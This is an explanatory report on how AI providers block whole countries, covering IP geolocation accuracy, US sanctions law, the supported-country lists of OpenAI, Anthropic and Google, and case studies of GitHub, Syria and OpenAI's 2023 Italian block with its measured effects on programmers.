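# Country-level blocking of AI services: what misuse it stops and whom it shuts out

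## What a country block is and how it places a user

A country block, also called geoblocking, is a provider's refusal to serve anyone it places in a given country. Online shops and streaming services used it long before AI companies did, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/302 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) restricts it in trade between member states. AI services usually publish a supported-region list, which names the countries where people may use the service, and block every country not on it. For example, OpenAI's help page *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* names well over a hundred countries and territories, but not China or Russia.

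A provider wants to prevent misuse such as fraud, hacking, military work and copying of the model. It can rarely tell a person's purpose in advance, but it can make a fair guess at their country, so it uses country as a proxy for purpose. This produces two kinds of error. Some misusers get through, either by appearing to be somewhere else or because they live in a permitted country. The other error is collateral exclusion, in which people who had no intention of misusing the service lose access to it. Better technology would remove only some of this exclusion, because a student in Tehran who would never misuse the service is still blocked when it correctly places her in Iran.

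A block's effect also depends on the evasion rate, which is the share of blocked people who reach the service anyway, and on substitution, which is blocked users switching to another model or tool that serves the same purpose. A block does little to hinder a misuser who switches to an equally good model.

### Who blocks, and why

A state censor works on the network inside the user's own country, often to block a service that would accept the user. *ICLab* (Niaki, Cho and colleagues, 2019) describes the main techniques, which are forging the answer when a browser looks up a site's address, dropping the connection, injecting false data into it, or passing all web traffic through a filter. The ICLab platform found 3,602 blocked web addresses across 60 countries in 2017 and 2018.

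A model provider such as OpenAI refuses users from its own end, as does a downstream defender, which is a website, shop or software project that blocks countries to protect itself. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) found two sites, including the American kitchenware retailer Williams-Sonoma, that refused every test connection from Africa and none from anywhere else. An app store decides which apps to offer in each country, so an app can disappear from the store in one country while its website still loads there.

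The categories overlap, because a government can have a company refuse visitors on its behalf. Niaki and colleagues found that the blogging service WordPress.com appeared to be withholding political and religious blogs from visitors in Turkey and Russia at those governments' request.

Companies that block of their own accord, or under their own country's law, have four main motives:

- **Law.** A sanction, statute or court order forbids the service, as when Google refused connections from Iran to comply with US sanctions.
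- **National security.** The provider wants to keep its model from hostile states and the firms they control, which might use it for military or intelligence work or for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.
- **Fraud.** A shop gets many bad orders or automated attacks from a country and few real customers, and drops the whole country.
- **Regulatory risk.** Nothing forbids the service, but the provider doubts that it meets local rules and stays away.

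To avoid legal risk, a company may also over-comply, refusing more users or services than the law requires.

### How a service places a user

A service starts placing a user before they type anything, because every request carries an IP address, the number to which the network sends the reply. The service looks up the address in a geolocation database, checks the resulting country against its list, and answers or refuses. A handful of companies sell or give away these databases. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) explains how the companies build them from registry records of who holds which addresses, internet routing data, location lists that network operators publish, and measurements of how long an address takes to reply. The companies then group neighbouring addresses into ranges and give each range a single location.

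The provider may also ask for a telephone number at sign-up, read the card's country at payment, and demand an identity document later on. These signals do not all measure the same thing. Suppose an engineer with a Russian passport lives in Berlin, works for the German subsidiary of a Chinese company and is spending a week in Istanbul. A provider that supports Germany and Turkey but not Russia or China would accept her if it checked only her location or residence, but refuse her if it checked her nationality or who controls her employer.

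| Signal | What it measures | Legitimate user it can shut out | Misuser it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection joins the internet now | A traveller passing through a blocked country | Anyone whose traffic comes out abroad |
| Telephone number | The country of the issuing operator, often a past residence | An emigrant who kept the old number | A holder of a foreign number |
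| Payment card | The country of the issuing bank, usually residence | A foreign student who still banks at home | A customer of a reseller who pays abroad |
| App-store account region | The country set on the account, usually the billing country | A migrant who never changed the setting | A holder of a second account |
| Identity document | Nationality for a passport, often residence for a driving licence | An exile from a blocked country | A citizen of a permitted country, wherever he lives |
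| Company ownership | Control | Staff abroad doing ordinary work for a foreign-owned firm | A firm whose real owners stay hidden |

The European regulation distinguishes nationality, residence and a company's place of establishment. It treats IP address, delivery address, choice of language and the country where a payment card was issued as indirect ways of sorting people by these categories. Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC, gives the example of an Irish trader that accepts one brand of credit card but refuses cards of that brand issued by Austrian banks.

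AI companies combine signals and require a user to pass all of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires users to have a phone number from a supported location and to be physically in one, according to its help page *Verify your phone number*. It does not accept internet telephone numbers, and nobody can skip verification. A resident of a supported country therefore cannot open an account if their only number comes from an unsupported one. A number does not identify one person, since Anthropic lets each number verify up to three accounts.

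Identity documents bring nationality into a system that began with location. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards. Its listed reasons for closing an account after a check include account creation from an unsupported location, but not nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram from people who said they lost their accounts after showing Russian documents. These are users' own reports, and they don't establish whether the passport itself or an earlier login from Russia caused the closures.

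Of the signals used to place a user, ownership depends least on where the user is. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies controlled by unsupported jurisdictions wherever they operate, including any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. In November 2026, Russian outlets announced that employees of Russian companies were about to lose Claude even if they worked abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the year before. An address lookup can't enforce this rule because it doesn't show who owns a company. Enforcement requires corporate records, and their accuracy depends on the registries they come from.

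### How accurate the address lookup is

IP geolocation databases usually get the country right for ordinary connections. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them against 37,302 observations of known position in 175 countries, and each gave the wrong country for fewer than 1%. The databases were much less accurate within countries. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Errors exceeded 100 km in 66 to 72% of cases in Africa and 9 to 20% in Europe. The researchers attribute much of this to the databases assigning a single location to each range of IP addresses, when about 70% of the mobile ranges in their data spanned more than 100 km.

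Such errors are tolerable when a block covers a whole country but not when it covers only part of one, because a database that misplaces a phone by 200 km can easily put it on the wrong side of a regional boundary. OpenAI's list includes a partial block, since it supports Ukraine only "with certain exceptions".

On a service with hundreds of millions of users, even 1% is millions of people, though only those the database wrongly places in a blocked country lose access. Most of the wrong-country cases in Europe and the Americas involved neighbours, such as German addresses placed in France. The risk of a wrongful refusal is therefore probably highest just across the border from a blocked country. Satellite connections can be misplaced over much longer distances, and two of the databases each put 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States. If a database made the same mistake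 with a blocked country, people there could use the service.

The sample also leaves out the hardest cases. Much of it came from school connections, and the team discarded any address that appeared at more than one school to exclude shared and VPN addresses. VPN traffic typically comes out of servers in data centres, which are far harder to place. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) looked up roughly 2,750 public test servers and found that databases named the right country for 56 to 96% of them on IPv4, the older address format, depending on the database. IPinfo, which employs both authors, scored highest, and every other database scored below 65%. A likely reason for the low scores is that hosting firms register a block of addresses in one country and use it in another.

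Marques and Gasser, also of IPinfo, applied a physical test to a much larger set of addresses. Light in optical fibre travels about 204 km in a millisecond, so an address that replies to a probe within a 10-millisecond round trip can be at most about 1,020 km away. A database that places it farther away must be wrong. On 30 June 2026 the country estimates of four databases passed this test for 93.6 to 98.7% of IPv4 addresses and 80.7 to 89.0% of addresses in the newer IPv6 format. An estimate can pass and still be wrong, so true accuracy on that set is probably lower. The set included many routers and servers as well as homes, which helps explain why these results look worse than those of Nabi and colleagues. One database, MaxMind, had no location for about 7% of the IPv6 addresses, so a service that relies on it needs a default for them.

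Many people can share one IP address. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026), heavily shared addresses carry all cellular traffic in Mali, 87% in Algeria and 76% in Ethiopia. Sharing does not affect a country lookup, but a website that blocks one address for abuse may also block many other people who use it.

### Appearing to be somewhere else

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so that it seems to come from there. Companies use VPNs to protect staff connections and many individuals use them for privacy, so VPN use is weak evidence of bad intent. VPNs also don't reliably make users appear to be in the advertised country. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido, 2026) checked 221 addresses from four commercial VPNs. For 24 of them, a geolocation database disagreed with the advertised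 country, and another 24 failed a strict timing test. Some websites refuse all VPN traffic, which also turns away privacy-minded customers in permitted countries.

A residential proxy routes traffic through household connections, so that it appears to come from home users. The FBI's public warning *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (March 2026) notes that customers can choose the country, and even the city, from which they appear to come. The traffic passes through televisions, picture frames, phones and routers, many of whose owners never agreed to it. The database can therefore be right about the device's location while the person using the proxy is in another country. Criminal and state-backed hackers use such networks heavily. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) reports that Google saw more than 550 threat groups, some of them from China,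 North Korea, Iran and Russia, on a single network in one week of January 2026.

A relay service is a reseller that holds accounts in a permitted country and passes on requests from users in a blocked one. The provider sees an account with an acceptable address, telephone number and payment card, all of which may be genuine, so it has to rely on indirect signs of where the user is. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* says that Anthropic monitors one such sign, the time zone set on a user's computer.

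### What the refused user sees

A website may show a block page that explains the refusal, and the server sends the browser a three-digit status code with it. Code 403, "Forbidden", is a general refusal. *RFC 7725* (Bray, 2016), the standard that introduced code 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", reserves it for access denied because of a legal demand. A shop that blocks a country because of fraud should therefore send 403.

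Sites follow the standard loosely. Niaki and colleagues found 23 websites that sent 451, and six other web addresses that sent 403 with a page barring the visitor's location. Three of those six were gambling sites that cited local regulations. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* recorded block pages that arrived with code 200, which normally signals success. Bray warns that users cannot rely on 451, because some authorities may forbid a site to disclose the demand to block. A count of error codes will therefore miss some blocks. State censors can hide their blocks completely by imitating a network fault. Yemen, for example, showed a block page for pornography, which is illegal there, but disguised its blocking of legal but unwelcome political content.

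European law is stricter about explanations. When a legal requirement forces a trader to block customers from another member state, the trader must give them a clear and specific reason in the language of the site they tried to reach.

AI services mostly enforce country blocks through accounts. OpenAI shows its "unsupported country" message when someone tries to sign up or to create an API key, the credential a program uses to call the model. A person who already has an account can lose it later, along with any work stored in it. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users can reach the appeal form only by logging in to the banned account. People whose accounts Anthropic closed for breaking its usage policy can also log in to export their data.

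## Sanctions law and the lists of supported countries

American AI companies must obey US sanctions wherever their users are. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs two kinds of sanctions programme. One kind, the comprehensive programme or embargo, forbids Americans to trade in goods or services with a whole territory without an exemption or licence. Embargoes cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the parts of Ukraine's Donetsk and Luhansk regions where Russian-backed authorities declared independence. Syria was under an embargo until 30 June 2025.

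A list-based sanctions programme names particular people, companies and state bodies. Americans may not deal with them or with firms they own at least half of, but may still deal with everyone else in the country. A provider can therefore comply by screening names instead of blocking the whole country.

### Liability without intent

OFAC can fine a company that did not know it was serving someone in an embargoed territory, a standard known as strict liability. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful. Under the statute behind most sanctions programmes, the maximum civil penalty in 2025 was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

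BitPay, an American firm that processes cryptocurrency payments for shops, screened the shops, which were its direct customers, but not the shoppers, even though it held IP addresses for some of them. Between 2013 and 2018, shoppers in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria spent about $129,000 through its system. In February 2021 BitPay paid $507,375 to settle 2,102 apparent violations of US sanctions. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken checked where customers were when they opened accounts, but not when they traded later. In November 2022 it settled for about $362,000 over trades by people who appeared to be in Iran.

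Almost every online service logs IP addresses, and a company that does will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known where its users were. Blocking every address in an embargoed country is a cheap precaution, and OFAC considers a company's compliance measures when it sets a penalty.

### What the exemptions allow

Since 1988 Congress has exempted "information or informational materials" from most sanctions, so Americans may sell books and films to embargoed countries. OFAC applies the exemption only to works that were complete at the time of the transaction. A chatbot writes its answer after the user asks, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it.

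Licences give AI companies more freedom to serve sanctioned countries. A general licence is a standing permission that anyone may use without applying, while a specific licence goes to a single applicant. OFAC issued Iran General License D-2 on 23 September 2022, when Iran's government was cutting internet access during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody. The licence lets companies supply Iranians with services for communicating over the internet, including social media, video conferencing, e-learning, automated translation and web maps, along with the cloud services that support them. The previous version covered only "personal" communications. OFAC dropped that word, which had raised the question of how a company could verify each user's purpose. OFAC also widened a similar permission for Cuba in May 2024.

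D-2 does not mention general-purpose chatbots. A lawyer could argue that the licence covers an AI model that translates and tutors. But the same model also writes industrial software and analyses business data, and no lawyer could promise that OFAC would accept those uses as communication. The company would still have to block Iranians listed by name under other sanctions programmes.

### Why firms refuse more than they must

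Suppose an AI company thinks, but is not sure, that a general licence covers its chatbot in a sanctioned country. It could win 50,000 users there, of whom 1,000 would pay $20 a month, bringing in $240,000 a year. If OFAC disagreed about the licence, each monthly payment could count as a separate violation, making 12,000 violations a year with a theoretical maximum penalty above $4.5 billion. Real settlements are far smaller. At BitPay's average of about $241 per violation, the fine would be about $2.9 million, or twelve years of revenue. Ignoring other costs, the company would expect to profit only if it put the chance of such a fine below about 8%.

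The company would also have to pay for legal advice and name screening before it earned anything. In Iran it might earn almost nothing, because Visa and Mastercard do not work with Iranian banks.

In October 2019 Adobe, which makes Photoshop, announced that it would close every account in Venezuela, more than US sanctions required. Two months earlier the US government had frozen the property of Venezuela's government but left private Venezuelans free to trade with Americans. Adobe reversed the decision before the end of the month, after obtaining a licence.

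Companies can also inherit a block from a supplier. When GitLab, a site for storing code, moved its service to Google's cloud in 2018, users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria lost access, because Google refused traffic from those places.

### How much blocking researchers found

*403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) was the first large study of websites that themselves block visitors by country. The researchers focused on content delivery networks and cloud hosts, the companies that serve web pages on behalf of other sites. Many of these companies let a customer block a country by changing a setting, and then show visitors from that country a standard refusal page. The researchers looked for those pages to tell country blocks apart from state censorship and automatic defences against bots. They requested the 10,000 most popular websites from thousands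 of connections in 177 countries, then extended the test to a sample from the top million. They also checked their results against data from Cloudflare, one of the largest such networks.

In nearly every country, at least one of the popular sites blocked users, but the median was only three sites. Syria had the most, at 71, and Iran, Sudan, Cuba and Russia also had very high rates. Finance and banking sites accounted for much of the blocking in all five countries, which McDonald and colleagues attribute to US sanctions.

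Sudan is an exception because the United States lifted most of its embargo there in October 2017, a year before the study appeared. Some of the blocking there probably continued after the rule behind it had ended. The figures are likely to be too low, because the method could detect only sites that used the standard refusal pages. It would miss a service that shows its home page to everyone and refuses people at sign-up, as AI services often do.

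Ablove and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, studied only Cuba but looked for more kinds of refusal. They tested 10,000 popular domains and counted every failure they could trace to the site's side, from a name lookup that returned nothing to a full block page. They found 546 blocked domains, or more than 5%. The two studies used different methods, so the gap between 71 and 546 does not show that blocking grew. About 88% of the blocked domains gave the visitor no useful explanation, and 32 sent a block page with the status code for success. The team also surveyed a small group of Cuban users. When a site fails without explanation, a Cuban user can't easily tell whether the cause is the Cuban state, a poor connection or a block by an American company.

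Neither study shows how many of these blocks the law required. The law may require a bank to refuse Cubans, but it almost certainly does not require a newspaper to do so.

### GitHub, 2019 to 2021

In July 2019 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Users there lost access to paid features and to private repositories, which only invited people can see. Public repositories stayed open. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, wrote that sanctions had forced the change and that the company based the restrictions on residence and location, not nationality. Iranian developers complained that they had received no warning and no chance to copy their private work. Friedman replied that GitHub understood the law to forbid advance notice.

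GitHub's restrictions seem to have stopped little misuse, because anyone in Tehran could still download the open-source software on the site, which was most of what a hostile programmer might want from it. People with private projects, including freelancers and small firms, lost the most. GitHub forbade them to hide their location with a VPN, and it offered an appeal form to people it had flagged by mistake, such as travellers.

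GitHub then spent about two years persuading OFAC to grant a specific licence. In January 2021 it announced that developers in Iran could use the whole service, free and paid. Crimea and Syria stayed restricted. Friedman said the company had shown OFAC that developers' use of GitHub served the US policy of promoting free speech and the flow of information. The embargo on Iran had not changed, and the licence covered only GitHub. A smaller competitor would have had to apply for its own, which takes time and lawyers.

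### The three lists compared

The lists below come from OpenAI and Google as of June 2026 and from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* as of April 2026. The OpenAI and Google lists cover the API, which lets programs call a model. OpenAI's list for ordinary users, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, omits the same places apart from some small territories.

| Territory | US sanctions | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
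|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea | Embargo | No | No | No |
| Syria | Embargo ended June 2025 | No | No | No |
| Russia, Belarus | Many named persons; strict export controls | No | No | No |
| China, Hong Kong, Macau | Named persons; export controls | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | Measures against the government, no embargo on private citizens | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Named persons | Yes | No | No |
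| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Named persons at most | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kosovo | Named persons at most | No | No | Yes |

Of all these places, only Cuba, Iran and North Korea were under a country-wide embargo in 2026. Companies read the same law differently in the case of Afghanistan. The United States sanctions the Taliban, but in February 2022 OFAC issued a general licence that permits most dealings with the country. OpenAI serves Afghanistan, while Anthropic and Google do not.

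Anthropic leaves out 13 countries that OpenAI serves, with a combined population of roughly half a billion. The United States has had a list-based sanctions programme related to each of them, which suggests that Anthropic may treat such a programme as a warning about the whole country. If so, it is inconsistent, since it serves Iraq and Lebanon, which also have programmes. Anthropic cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" in its 2025 announcement. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also require users to comply separately with its regional policy and with export law, so the policy can be stricter than the law.

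China, Hong Kong and Macau are missing from the lists for reasons other than an embargo. Anthropic cites Chinese laws that can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. The US ended Hong Kong's separate treatment under its export rules in 2020, the year Beijing imposed its national security law on the city. A provider that refuses China on security grounds would have trouble justifying an exception for Hong Kong, where mainland firms can easily open an office. Google directs people in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, although that has its own restrictions.

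Belarus is on none of the lists because it is treated much like Russia. Russia launched part of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine from Belarus, and the US Commerce Department soon put Belarus under export controls close to Russia's. Sanctions on named people and companies do not forbid selling an AI subscription to a teacher in Minsk. The clearest difference among the three lists is Venezuela, which only Google's includes. Adobe's reversal in 2019 suggests that the law can allow companies to serve private Venezuelans.

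Some gaps look like accidents. Kosovo, whose independence the United States recognises, appears only on Google's list. Greenland is on OpenAI's list for ChatGPT but not on its API list. Google supports the uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands but not French Polynesia. When a company lists the regions it supports, any place it overlooks is refused by default. DeepL's *Restricted Territories* (2025) instead lists the places where the German translation company refuses service, so an overlooked place is served. It names Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and the occupied regions of Ukraine, and gives legal compliance as the reason.

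OpenAI at first refused service to all of Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Ukraine removed from list of countries where Chat GPT is not available* reports that the Ministry of Digital Transformation won access for all but the occupied territories after official letters, calls and a meeting with the company's management. OpenAI may have thought it safer to refuse the whole country because IP address databases often misplace people within a country.

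Anthropic now excludes Crimea and the Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia regions, according to the company list quoted in *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа к нейросети* (2026), an article in the Russian tabloid Life.ru. The US embargo does not cover Kherson or Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, so the exclusion shuts out Ukrainians living under their own government.

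### Syria after the embargo

Syria offers a rare test of how much blocking depends on sanctions law, because the law changed and companies' lists of supported countries can be checked afterwards. In May 2025 OFAC issued Syria General License 25, which allowed most transactions that the US embargo had forbidden. On 30 June the US president signed an order ending the sanctions programme. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the sanctions had meant that Syrian developers couldn't use Google's cloud, students couldn't download classroom software, and start-ups couldn't take payments. EFF also says that without the Google Play store, people had trouble getting secure copies of Signal and WhatsApp, which exposed their messages to surveillance.

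Some companies moved quickly. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, gave Syrian residents full access in June 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Binance now available to Syrian residents after lifting of sanctions*). It had pleaded guilty to sanctions violations in the United States less than two years earlier, so it had more reason than most to be careful. Apple and GitHub also needed permission from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of American software separately from OFAC and created a licence exception for Syria in September. The App Store returned that month, according to The New Arab's *Apple products, App Store return to Syria amid US sanctions easing* (2025). Linksvayer's *GitHub is enabling broader access for developers in Syria* announced the return of private and paid features, including GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

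Google's services have come back more slowly. Daily Sabah's *Google services start resuming in Syria after years-long ban* quotes Syria's communications minister as saying that each service needed its own legal approval, technical changes, testing and phased launch. Forty Syrians working at Google were helping his ministry speed this up. Meanwhile, many Syrians had been reaching Google Play through VPNs.

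Syria was still missing from OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported countries in June 2026, a year after the embargo ended. In November, *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, still named Syria among the countries missing from Anthropic's list. Meduza compared Anthropic's May and November lists and found them identical. Syrian developers have asked OpenAI about this on its forum. One post, *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, cites the Treasury's announcements and asks the compliance team to look again. A reply to another, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, points out that availability also depends on legal, compliance and operational requirements.

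That reply may be right, since companies must still screen for Syrians listed under other sanctions programmes, and few Syrians have a bank card that works abroad. But GitHub faced the same obstacles and had an AI product available in Syria within three months of the embargo's end, so low priority is a more likely explanation than legal doubt.

Enforcement can also be looser than the list of supported countries. In *Access to ChatGPT from Iran without VPN (May 2025)* (2025), a user in Iran reported that ChatGPT had opened from an Iranian address with no VPN, although Iran was not on the list. This is one person's account, and the user could not tell whether OpenAI had changed its policy or made a mistake.

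### Who bears the cost

The strongest argument for over-compliance is that a company can't tell a listed person from an ordinary one at sign-up. Iran's security services and state firms are under sanctions wherever they connect from, and people who work for them won't say so. Refusing the whole country means the company doesn't have to guess and protects it from fines it could incur without knowing. This is sensible for a small firm with few prospective customers there.

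The company's calculation leaves out most of the people affected, because 49,000 of the 50,000 users in the example above would pay nothing. Some of them would turn to a VPN or another model, but a VPN costs money and may bring legal trouble at home. A state agency can more easily afford to get round the block, so a country block probably excludes ordinary users more reliably than the listed persons it is meant to keep out. The block also works against American policy, since OFAC wrote D-2 to help Iranians communicate.

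The argument for caution is weaker for a company the size of Google or OpenAI, which already employs sanctions lawyers and screens customers in other countries. It is weaker still in countries with no embargo. Serving Ethiopia carries little more sanctions risk than serving Iraq, and exclusion harms Ethiopians as much as it would under an embargo.

OFAC could reduce the legal doubt by adding AI assistants to the services that D-2 lists, as it did with automated translation in 2022. That would help most in Iran, where it is unclear whether companies may offer them. It would not help Syrians, because companies already have permission to serve them but have not yet done so.

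## OpenAI's blocks in Italy in 2023 and in China in 2024

Most country blocks begin before anyone in the country has used the service, so there is no earlier use to compare with. OpenAI has twice withdrawn access people already relied on. In spring 2023 it closed ChatGPT to all of Italy for four weeks. In July 2024 it cut off developers in China who had been using its API, although China had never been on its list of supported regions. Economists have studied the Italian block in some detail. For China, the best evidence concerns scientific writing and predates the cut-off.

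### Why OpenAI left Italy

On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' personal data. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. The Garante (2024) later recounted two further grounds: some of the information about people in ChatGPT's answers was false, and OpenAI had no means of keeping out children under 13, although it meant the service for older users.

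Italy's order restricted data processing. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI complied by refusing connections from Italian IP addresses. The Decoder (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. According to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, so users had no time to prepare.

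In Italy, the regulator suspected OpenAI of wrongdoing, not its users, and the block shut out the people whose data the regulator wanted to protect. For four weeks, it stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations from people in Italy, except those who connected through a VPN. It did not affect the data OpenAI had already used for training.

The order's main value was as leverage. OpenAI wrote to the authority on 3 April and met its commissioners by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April:

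- a public notice explaining how OpenAI uses personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well as users;
- a tool for objecting to that use, open to non-users;
- a tool for correcting false personal information or, where correction was technically impossible, erasing it;
- a link to the notice that people would see before signing up;
- a new legal basis for training on users' data, either consent or "legitimate interest" instead of the user's contract;
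- an easy way for users to object to training on their own conversations, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest;
- an age gate that turned away anyone who declared themselves under 18.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to propose real age verification by the end of May and to pay for an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes a new page telling users and non-users what personal data OpenAI trains on. OpenAI offered its opt-out form to all European users, although the order covered only people connecting from Italy, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The protection for children was much weaker, because a ten-year-old could pass the age gate by typing a false date of birth.

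It is unclear whether the authority needed a block to get these changes. OpenAI offered within days to cooperate, and an order with a deadline might have produced the same changes without shutting anyone out. But the company made seven changes in under a month while losing a large European market, and regulators rarely get results that fast.

### What happened to Italian programmers

Programmers on GitHub leave a public, time-stamped record of their work, so researchers used these records to measure the block's effect on output. All the studies use a difference-in-differences design, which compares Italian developers with developers in neighbouring or similar countries before and after the block began. If Italian output falls and French output does not, the difference is probably due to the block.

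Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first estimate, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the block was still in force. They followed about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France and looked mainly at releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 2.4%. The fall lasted two working days and is the source of the often repeated claim that the block halved Italian developers' output.

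The estimate was fragile. Releases are rare, and the broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The paper's main table tests four measures on two groups of users over two periods, and only one of the sixteen results is significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with the four from 3 to 6 April. Output across all Italian users did not change detectably. Among those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced users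 closed fewer issues (reported bugs or requests), but their work otherwise changed little.

The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT in early 2023 gave confident wrong answers about code, and beginners took longest to notice. It cites a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors. It also acknowledges that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the rise in accepted changes remained strong, but the rise in the amount of work was only weakly significant on one measure and not significant on the other two.

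*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of chatbot use in Italy, still cites the first version as evidence that coding productivity fell significantly until users found ways around the block.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different result again. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, the four weeks during it and four weeks after. They measured output as the total of new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes to other people's projects. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the block and recovered afterwards. Among the newest quarter of accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT came back.

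| Study | Sample | Part of the block covered | All developers | Less experienced developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | About 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First five working days studied | Releases halved for two days among users with a listed organisation; no clear change in other measures | Fewer releases among users with few followers, but no clear change for newer accounts |
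| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days | No clear change | Output up by about 8% |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the period, since four days is too short to show much in software development. Their own estimate for the first week of the block, which includes the four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, is evidence against this. It shows a fall of 8.7%, larger than the average for the whole month. The fall is clear in the first week, weaker in the fourth, and indistinguishable from zero in the second and third. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, and these choices may matter more than the length of the period.

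The safest reading is that the block reduced Italian programmers' public output by between zero and about 6%, and that nobody knows whether it raised or lowered beginners' output. Even if the average loss was 6%, some people could have lost much more. If a third of these developers used ChatGPT regularly and none got round the block, those users would have lost about 19% of their output.

Some other findings in *Beyond Code* are weaker than its main result. Developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, but this result is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Reviews, discussions and bug reports rose by 9.6% after ChatGPT returned, and *Beyond Code* suggests that the tool freed time for working with others. But these activities did not fall when developers lost ChatGPT, so something else may explain the rise.

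All these figures describe public code, not the work of pupils, translators or office staff. Savat's business-school article *A cautionary tale* (2023) cites a study of Italian companies' share prices during the block as evidence that it hurt business. Share prices reflect what investors expected, though, not how much work was lost. Coding models have improved so much since 2023 that a similar block today would probably disrupt programmers' work far more.

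### What Italians did instead

Google searches about VPNs jumped in Italy on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that they rose 52 points above the level predicted from searches in other European countries, on Google's 0-to-100 index. Interest faded over the next three days. Use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers, also rose. The increase was concentrated in Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and censors to recognise, and averaged about 9% over the week.

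These figures show that many people looked for a way round the block, but they do not measure how many succeeded. A person who searches for a VPN may fail to install one, or may already have one and never search. Searches may have dropped after three days because people had found a tool or because they had given up. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so evasion was probably easier at home than in the office.

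Bonabi and colleagues assume evasion was rarest in the first week, and take the 8.7% fall that week as evidence that VPNs did not distort their results. But the search data suggest that people rushed to find a workaround on the first working day. Both could be true if people needed some days to get a workaround working. That would also explain the recovery in the second and third weeks, but not the renewed fall in the fourth.

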